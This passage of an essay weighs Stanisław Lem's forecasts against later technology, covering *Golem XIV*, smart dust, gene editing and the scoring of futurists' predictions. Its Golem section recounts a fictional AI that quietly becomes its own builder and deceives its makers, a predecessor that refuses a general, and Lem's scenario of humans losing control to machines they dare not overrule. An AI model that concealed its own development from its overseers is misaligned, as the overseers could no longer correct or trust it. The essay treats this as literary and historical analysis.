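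To translate, Lem's machine turns each text into a shape in a "space of meanings". Dostoevsky's novels together form a ring with a gap between *The Possessed* and *The Brothers Karamazov*, and the machine closes this gap without a model of his personality. Language models also represent words and passages as positions in a space with many dimensions, where similar meanings tend to lie close together. By coincidence, the transformer, the network design behind most of these models, first appeared in a 2017 paper on machine translation.

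Lem's machines could imitate a writer only if that writer had left something unsaid. They produced only the final chapters of *The Castle* for Kafka, because he had already reached his limits. Real models will imitate nearly any author, usually competently, but no scholar has yet mistaken the result for a lost masterpiece. The survey also reports that machine writing put only the makers of thrillers, pornography and science fiction out of work. It does not mention translators and copywriters, whose jobs are more at risk.

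### Golem XIV and the danger from machines

In *Golem XIV*, whose foreword belongs to the same collection, the United States sets up an "Intellectronical Board" in 1986, and machines break the "intelligence barrier" just after 2000. The first Golem, a military computer, starts work at the White House in 2020. In 2023 Golem XII refuses to co-operate with a general after assessing his intelligence. Its replacement, Golem XIV, takes nearly two years to set up. *Potwór z Massachusetts* (Bereś, 2015) gives a date of about 2025, which fits this timeline. Golem XIV then declares that it has no interest in American supremacy, and the Pentagon eventually lends it to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where it lectures to scientists.

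The barrier did not fall around 2000, but Lem's guess that scientists would begin to learn from a machine in the mid-2020s was excellent. His hardware forecasts were mixed. He was close when he wrote that 20,000 logical elements would fit into a poppy seed by the end of the century. A Pentium 4 processor of 2000 had about 190,000 transistors per square millimetre, so at four transistors to a simple logic gate, a chip the size of a poppy seed held somewhat more than 20,000 gates. He also expected the machines to compute with light, but processors still use electricity, and light mostly carries data between them. He expected the Pentagon to pay, but private companies have financed most of the work.

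The Golems are also products of evolution. The federal computer network breeds 65 generations of minds in a decade, at night, when few people use it. Real training adjusts a single neural network instead of selecting among a population, and people still decide on each new design.

Golem's builders try to make its loyalty as firm as an evolved instinct. A professor objects that a sufficiently intelligent machine could question any value and get round the ones it cannot openly oppose. The government ridicules him, and successive prototypes pass their tests. Developers who train models to behave well face the same difficulty today, because good behaviour in a test may not carry over to other situations. Golem gradually becomes its own builder without telling anyone, and later compares itself to Daedalus, who did not tell King Minos about feathers and wax.

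Orliński (2026), in *AI, czyli scenariusze końca świata*, argues that Lem described long ago how AI could kill us all. In his view, researchers who issue such warnings avoid saying how or why it would happen, so the public has to imagine it and can draw on Lem. He sets aside the jokes, such as a story about ever more intelligent washing machines, and counts *Golem XIV* among the few works of fiction in which Lem seriously tried to forecast. The article lists air traffic control, nuclear safety, railways and water treatment among the systems that now depend on networks. Orliński also supposes, on thin evidence, that the warnings themselves come from Lem, because Silicon Valley reads him and some leading AI researchers are Polish.

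*Golem XIV* supports only part of this reading. The machine deceives its makers, but the foreword says that it cares nothing for power and that humanity is therefore in no danger of a takeover. *Summa* denies that thinking machines will revolt and calls the fear an old myth about Satan. Lem found it more plausible that machines would cause harm by doing what people built them for. His example was a steel mill, proposed by the management theorist Stafford Beer, that would regulate itself like a living organism. Such a mill might dismiss its workers or bankrupt every competitor because this kept it running, without knowing that it was doing harm.

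A government could put a larger machine in charge of the smaller ones, with human supervisors above it. The supervisors would need their own machines to check its decisions, and when the results differed they could only toss a coin. Lem thought a law against machines too complex for people to check would fail because the economy would need them. People would stop ignoring the machine's advice after a few painful mistakes. He did not predict that anyone would die of this, but people could lose control this way without an enemy, and a system nobody dares to overrule can do a lot of damage when it is wrong.

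### Ingenious sand

Lem borrowed the term molectronics for devices that engineers would build from single atoms, as builders now use bricks. On Lem.pl he named molectronics and virtual reality as the two trends he had invented that had since become real. He expected technology to move from large objects such as cars, tanks and planes to tiny ones, including weapons. He later forecast "ingenious sand", which he equated with what scientists call smart dust, very small sensors that can compute and communicate.

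Lem's best-known machines of this kind are in *The Invincible* (1964). A spaceship's crew finds a planet where clouds of tiny metal particles attack anything that disturbs them. A single particle is harmless and has almost no intelligence, but millions together produce a magnetic field strong enough to erase the memories of people and computers. One scientist guesses that the particles descend from machines that an alien expedition left behind, and that in a long struggle the small, simple machines beat the large, clever ones because they needed little energy and could combine.

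Some parts of Lem's ingenious sand now exist. In December 2025 teams led by Marc Miskin at the University of Pennsylvania and David Blaauw at the University of Michigan described swimming robots measuring about 0.2 by 0.3 by 0.05 millimetres. Each carries a processor and a temperature sensor and is powered by light. These robots are the closest anyone has come to ingenious sand, but they cannot leave the liquid they swim in, fly in a cloud, repair themselves or reproduce. The drones that fly in large formations today are many thousands of times bigger.

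Building with single atoms is still confined to laboratories. Researchers at IBM spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms in 1989, and chemists can fold strands of DNA into chosen shapes. Factories make chips with parts a few nanometres thick, but they deposit and etch whole layers rather than placing atoms one by one. The shrinking of electronics has confirmed the direction of Lem's forecast, but it has not made large machines obsolete. Vehicles must still be large enough to carry passengers, and the tiny computers have mostly been built into cars and planes.

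### Growing theories and redesigning bodies

In *Summa*, Lem proposed "information farming", a process that would produce theories by taking information directly from nature, without going through a human or an electronic brain. He wanted it to work like heredity, which accumulates information without any brain. In a passage that Brown quotes, Lem says that the language of the chromosomes "constructs philosophers, while ours constructs only philosophies". Genetic variation produces many candidates, the environment removes the ones that fail, and what remains is in effect knowledge about the world. A bat's genes, for example, contain a working solution for navigating by echoes.

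Biologists already breed useful molecules in this way. In directed evolution, which won Frances Arnold a Nobel Prize in 2018, they mutate an enzyme, keep the variants that work best and repeat. This produces a better enzyme but doesn't explain why it is better. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, comes closer to Lem's idea. A language model proposes changes to a computer program, an automatic test scores them, and the next round builds on the best versions. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method known since 1969. But people still choose the problem and write the test, and nobody has grown a theory without first asking for one. The model that proposes the changes is also the sort of electronic brain that Lem hoped to leave out.

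Biotechnology uses living matter as a material and has little to do with farming information, although people often cite it in Lem's favour. An international consortium finished the last synthetic chromosome of baker's yeast in January 2025. In September of that year, Brian Hie and colleagues at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI models trained on DNA to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of about 300 designs worked. Lem had urged people to learn the language of the chromosomes, and these models can now write in it, although nobody fully understands its grammar. All these genomes still need an existing cell to run them, and no laboratory has built a human genome from scratch.

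Cloning is routine for some animals. Companies clone pets and horses for customers, and Chinese researchers cloned monkeys in 2018, but nobody has shown that they have cloned a person. In late 2023, regulators in Britain and the United States approved the first treatment based on the gene-editing tool CRISPR, for sickle-cell disease. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, for a rare liver disorder with a gene-editing therapy they had designed in about six months for his mutation alone.

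These treatments repair a body so that it works as other bodies do, and patients do not pass the changes on to their children. Autoevolution, the deliberate redesign of human biology, would go much further. Majewski (2018), in *Between an Animal and a Machine*, reads the whole of *Summa* as a utopian plan for it, in which humanity would leave haphazard evolution behind and regulate its own physical features. He argues that the plan tacitly assumes people are rational. The one known attempt at heritable editing gives some reason to doubt that assumption. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV, even though doctors had safer ways to protect them. A court later sent him to prison.

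Lem did not think every possible redesign was worth having. He wrote that people might one day live practically for ever, but that they might have to give up the human body to do it, and that a goal can become absurd if reaching it requires too great a sacrifice.

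## Hits, misses and the problem of keeping score

Jerzy Jarzębski, a literary scholar who wrote an extensive commentary on Lem's collected works, said in 2000 that Lem's ideas about the future of technical civilisation had come true astonishingly well. Leś (2015), in *Summa technologiae odnaleziona w przekładzie*, quotes the remark from Jarzębski's afterword to *Summa* and adds that the biophysicist Peter Butko also praised the book in 2006 for being current. Konior reports that Butko considered *Summa* the equal of Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976) and Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), and noted that Lem had been the first to treat some of their subjects comprehensively. That comparison isn't really about forecasting, because Dawkins and Hofstadter are famous for explaining things, and *Summa* could match their books even if none of the machines it describes had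 ever appeared.

Lem.pl's *Lem at Amazon* quotes a *New Scientist* review that lists Lem's successes and calls it "amazing how much Lem got right, or even predicted". The list includes search engines, bionics, nanotechnology and the technological singularity, the point at which machines improve themselves faster than people can follow. The singularity is itself still a forecast, so that example credits Lem only with anticipating other people's prediction.

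Polak and Krzanowski (2022), in *Stanisław Lem's Visions of a Technological Future*, credit Lem with predicting the internet, robotics, AI, superintelligence and synthetic poetry, and attribute this to his use of thought experiments. In the stories of *The Cyberiad*, he sets up a situation far removed from existing technology and works out what would follow. They argue that if he had stayed closer to the hardware of his day, his stories would have gone out of date with it. In one story, the inventors defeat a pirate who craves information by building a demon that supplies him with endless true but useless facts. They read this as a warning that unfiltered information leads to stupor rather than enlightenment.

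They are probably right about that, but it weakens their case. A story that specifies no hardware contains little that could turn out wrong, and the pirate's fate fits television about as well as the internet. Polak and Krzanowski also count a vision as a success if engineers have realised it or shown it is feasible, and the second condition is far easier to meet. They exaggerate the difficulty, too, when they say the best computers of the time ran on electron tubes. Manufacturers had been selling transistor computers for several years by 1964.

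### Swirski's objections

Swirski approaches Lem by way of two older writers who look like prophets if only their successes are counted. In 1927 the American magazine editor Hugo Gernsback predicted that within twenty years aeroplanes would fly from New York to Paris in twelve hours and every home would have air conditioning. In the same article, he predicted that cancer would be gone by 1947 and that electric power would travel without wires. In a 1932 story about a newspaper from 1971, H. G. Wells foresaw colour printing and the end of the Soviet Union, but he also wrongly predicted a calendar of thirteen months, the extinction of gorillas and newspapers printed on an aluminium alloy.

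Swirski accuses Lem's admirers of reading him this way, and Lem of encouraging them. In his letters, Lem would point out a prediction that had come true, protest that he only wrote fiction, and then point out another. Swirski's complaint about claims without deadlines is part of the same charge, since an admirer can keep waiting for such a claim to come true without ever having to count it as a miss.

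His most interesting objection is that no novel describes a whole world, so readers fill the gaps with what they know. The Infor network in *Return from the Stars* is an enquiry service, but today's readers add web pages, email and shops to it. Lem's defenders then cite it when someone complains that he failed to foresee the internet.

Swirski sets too strict a standard for predicting cloning. He thinks it is absurd to say that Lem predicted it, because Lem never wrote about Crestview Genetics, an Argentine company that has cloned some fifty polo horses, at prices that can exceed half a million dollars each. That standard would rule out every forecast, since none names the firm and its customers.

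He is more generous about *Summa*, which he calls "remarkably savvy" in places. He thinks Lem anticipated the failure of searches for signals from other civilisations. Lem also seems to have suggested punctuated equilibrium, the theory that species stay much the same for long periods and change in short bursts, eight years before Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed it in 1972. The eight-year lead depends on whether the passage was in the first edition.

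Lem compared his own fiction with later science, which makes it hard for his defenders to argue that novels are not forecasts and should not be scored as such. In a letter of October 1974, he compared a "deliberately loony and absurd" theory of the origin of the universe, from a comic story he had written in 1970, with a serious paper that the physicist Edward Tryon had published in *Nature* three years later. If a joke can count as a hit because a physicist happened to agree with it, it is fair for Swirski to count Lem's misses as well.

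### Wrong dates and wrong sums

Some of Swirski's examples of misses are much more serious than others, and the trion is the most serious. People in *The Magellanic Cloud* invent it in the twenty-seventh century, but shops were selling compact discs in 1982, 27 years after the novel was published, so Lem's date is more than six hundred years too late. A pocket telephone that can fetch a book from a distant library resembles the Trion Library more closely than a compact disc does, but comparing the trion with the telephone instead would reduce the error by only a few decades.

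Lem probably did not calculate the date. The novel takes place in the thirty-second century, and he needed to give the trion a history. But he later claimed trions as a successful prediction in *The Megabit Bomb*, and if he takes credit for the device, the wrong date counts as a forecasting error.

The second example comes from *The Futurological Congress*, in which a Japanese delegate presents a building of 800 storeys that rises from the seabed to the stratosphere. Swirski takes its height as at least 10,000 metres, divides by 800 and gets 12.5 metres a storey, or five times the height of an ordinary ceiling. He calls this an egregious error. His division is correct, but the comparison with ceilings is unfair, because towers also contain thick floors, machinery and spires. The same calculation gives about five metres a storey for the Burj Khalifa in Dubai, which is 828 metres tall and has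 163 floors. Lem's storeys are still far too high for flats, but his building also has theatres, zoos and skating rinks. Lem was also making fun of people who propose such buildings, so it makes little sense to check whether the design is structurally sound.

The third is a matter of arithmetic. In *Return from the Stars*, Lem gives 11001000 as the binary form of 5,000, but that number is 128 + 64 + 8, or 200. The correct form is 1001110001000. When Swirski raised this in 1992, Lem blamed the typesetter. He could have been right, since dropping the first four digits and a later zero from the correct form gives the number in the book. Swirski adds that he pressed Lem for a correction for the next quarter of a century, and that it came only after Lem's death, in the Polish edition. But Lem died fourteen years after that conversation, so Swirski cannot have pressed him for that long.

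He also objects that Pirx, the hero of Lem's stories about a space pilot, gives his age in binary as "a hundred and eleven", which would make him seven. According to an editorial note to Swirski's article, a Polish edition of 2008 has "ten thousand one hundred and eleven". Read as binary, 10111 is 23, a plausible age for a young pilot. These slips, whoever made them, may count against Lem's care with numbers, but they are irrelevant to whether he foresaw electronic books.

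### What Lem left out

The failures Lem admitted matter more than his binary numbers. He changed his mind about how soon AI would come, and he admitted that the speed of computer development had taken him completely by surprise. He also acknowledged two gaps in *Summa*: how much capital biotechnology would attract and the ethics of its use. He left out the ethics deliberately, writing on Lem.pl that he had not wanted to deal with the methods biotechnology would provide for satisfying the human "penchant for evil".

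Swirski's polo horses illustrate the question about capital better than they illustrate his own argument. Nobody would arrive at polo by thinking about cells, but rich players wanted copies of their best horses and could pay for them. Other writers did ask who would pay. Leś considers the American novelist Daniel F. Galouye more perceptive than Lem about social and economic conditions. In Galouye's *Simulacron-3*, published in the same year as *Summa*, a company simulates a whole city to do market research on its inhabitants.

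In an interview in Academia's *Lem's Vision* (2017), Jarzębski also named a miss, Lem's early story "Friend", in which a computer tries to seize control of civilisation with the help of a lonely man. The computer fills a vast space lit by old-fashioned lamps, which amused Jarzębski because it would now be the size of a laptop. The story conflicts with Lem's later forecast that machines would shrink to grains of dust, and a list of his hits will include the dust and leave out the vast computer. Still, the miss looks smaller than it did in 2017. The strongest AI models now run in data centres that fill entire buildings, so a computer built to do what the one in "Friend" attempts would need a lot of space.

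By then Jarzębski no longer based Lem's reputation on prediction. He said Lem was great because he could draw conclusions from inventions in one field and apply them to others, not because he was always a step ahead of science.

### Who thought of it first

Lem wanted recognition for being first as well as for being right. According to Leś, Lem was bitter in 1991 that the American writer Howard Rheingold had received a large advance for a book on virtual reality. Later, he praised George Dyson's *Darwin Among the Machines* (1998) as solid work but complained that Dyson had published it thirty years after him. Leś points out that Dyson was building on an 1863 essay by the English writer Samuel Butler, who had applied Darwin's theory to machines a century before *Summa*.

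The idea of phantomatics has a longer history. Livingston traces it to Plato's cave, whose prisoners take shadows on a wall for the real world, and also mentions *The Invention of Morel* (1940) by the Argentine novelist Adolfo Bioy Casares. In that novel, a fugitive falls in love with a woman who never notices him, because she is a recording that a machine plays over and over. Neither the shadows nor the woman can respond, so these are forerunners of Lem's man on the veranda rather than of phantomatics proper. Leś names a closer forerunner, Stanley G. Weinbaum's story "Pygmalion's Spectacles" (1935). Its hero puts on spectacles and enters a film that he can smell and touch, and whose characters answer him.

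Lem was not the first to imagine an artificial world that responds to its visitor. Much of his chapter's value comes from asking, in unusual detail, how the machine would handle unexpected behaviour and how the visitor might detect the illusion.

He has a weaker claim to cloning, which he listed among his prognoses on Lem.pl. Swirski cites Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), where technicians split fertilised human eggs into dozens of identical embryos. In 1952, before *Summa* appeared, Robert Briggs and Thomas King cloned frogs by moving the nuclei of embryonic cells into eggs.

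### Three claims under different rules

The forecasts of the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov were easier to score than Lem's. In 1964 he described an imaginary visit to the World's Fair of 2014 for *The New York Times*, and Scientific American's *Asimov's Predictions from 1964* (2014) compared his predictions with what had happened. He had expected a world population of 6.5 billion, some 8 per cent below the magazine's figure of about 7.1 billion, and an American population of 350 million, some 10 per cent above its figure of 317 million. He was right about video calls but wrong to expect underground homes to be popular. The magazine listed moving pavements and colonies on the Moon separately, as things that people could have built but had not. A critic who judged forecasts only by whether they were possible would count these as hits too.

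More systematic scoring exists for Asimov and two of his rivals, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky asked the firm Arb Research to search about a third of their non-fiction for predictions. He chose the three because they are called the "Big Three" of science fiction, not because they were known for being right. Arb's scorers rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something with no trend behind it. Among predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead, Clarke got 47 per cent right and Heinlein 32 per cent.

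Asimov had 23 hits, 29 misses and 14 ambiguous cases. Karnofsky leaves out the ambiguous cases and gets a score of 44 per cent. Counting them all as misses would lower the score to 35 per cent, and counting them all as hits would raise it to 56 per cent. Asimov's score rises to 83 per cent if one keeps only the difficult, dated predictions about technology itself, but there are only six of those, five of them hits.

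Applied to Lem, the same procedure would discard the trion, the opton and Golem because they come from fiction. Most of the remaining predictions would have no date. When a date was missing, Arb generally filled in the average time span of the author's dated predictions, but Lem made so few of those that the average would mean very little.

Who does the scoring can matter even more than the procedure. Admirers of the American futurist Ray Kurzweil give him 86 per cent on a list of his predictions, while the programmer Dan Luu gave him 7 per cent on the same list. Luu found the predictions of several other futurists too vague or too far ahead to score, and the same is probably true of much of *Summa*. Luu also observes that someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 4 per cent right still has 20 hits, which is more than enough for an admiring article.

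Yu (2026), in *Science Fiction Predictions of AI*, compares famous stories with how AI actually developed, using fifteen criteria that cover how people built it, what it could do and how they used it. Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* comes first with 65 points out of 100. No work by Lem is in the top five, and the fifth-placed novel has 60 points, so he can have scored no more than that. Yu singles out Lem's electronic poet for its creative work, but creative quality is only one of the fifteen criteria. The ranking also depends on how much each group of criteria counts. On capabilities alone, Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) beats Chiang's novella by 7.0 to 4.7. Yu gives no credit for being early, although Heinlein was writing 44 years before Chiang, and Lem a year before Heinlein.

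Three of Lem's own claims show how much depends on the rule:

| Claim | Can engineers build it? | Is it in general use? | Was the timing right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One medium will store text, pictures and sound (the trion) | Yes | Yes | No, over 600 years too late |
| A machine will produce an illusion that nobody can detect (phantomatics) | Nobody knows yet | No | Lem gave no date |
| Air-cushion vehicles will replace cars | Yes, since the 1950s | No | Lem gave no date |

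Two of Lem's three forecasts were right about what engineers can build, or all three if an illusion of sight and sound is enough, as in Livingston's weaker thesis. Only one was right about what people use, and the only date he gave was wrong. The air-cushion vehicle is the clearest example of why forecasts without dates are hard to score. Asimov also expected ground traffic to travel on jets of compressed air, but he expected it by 2014, so his forecast can be marked wrong. Lem wrote only that it would happen eventually, so his forecast is still open, although few people would expect it to come true now.
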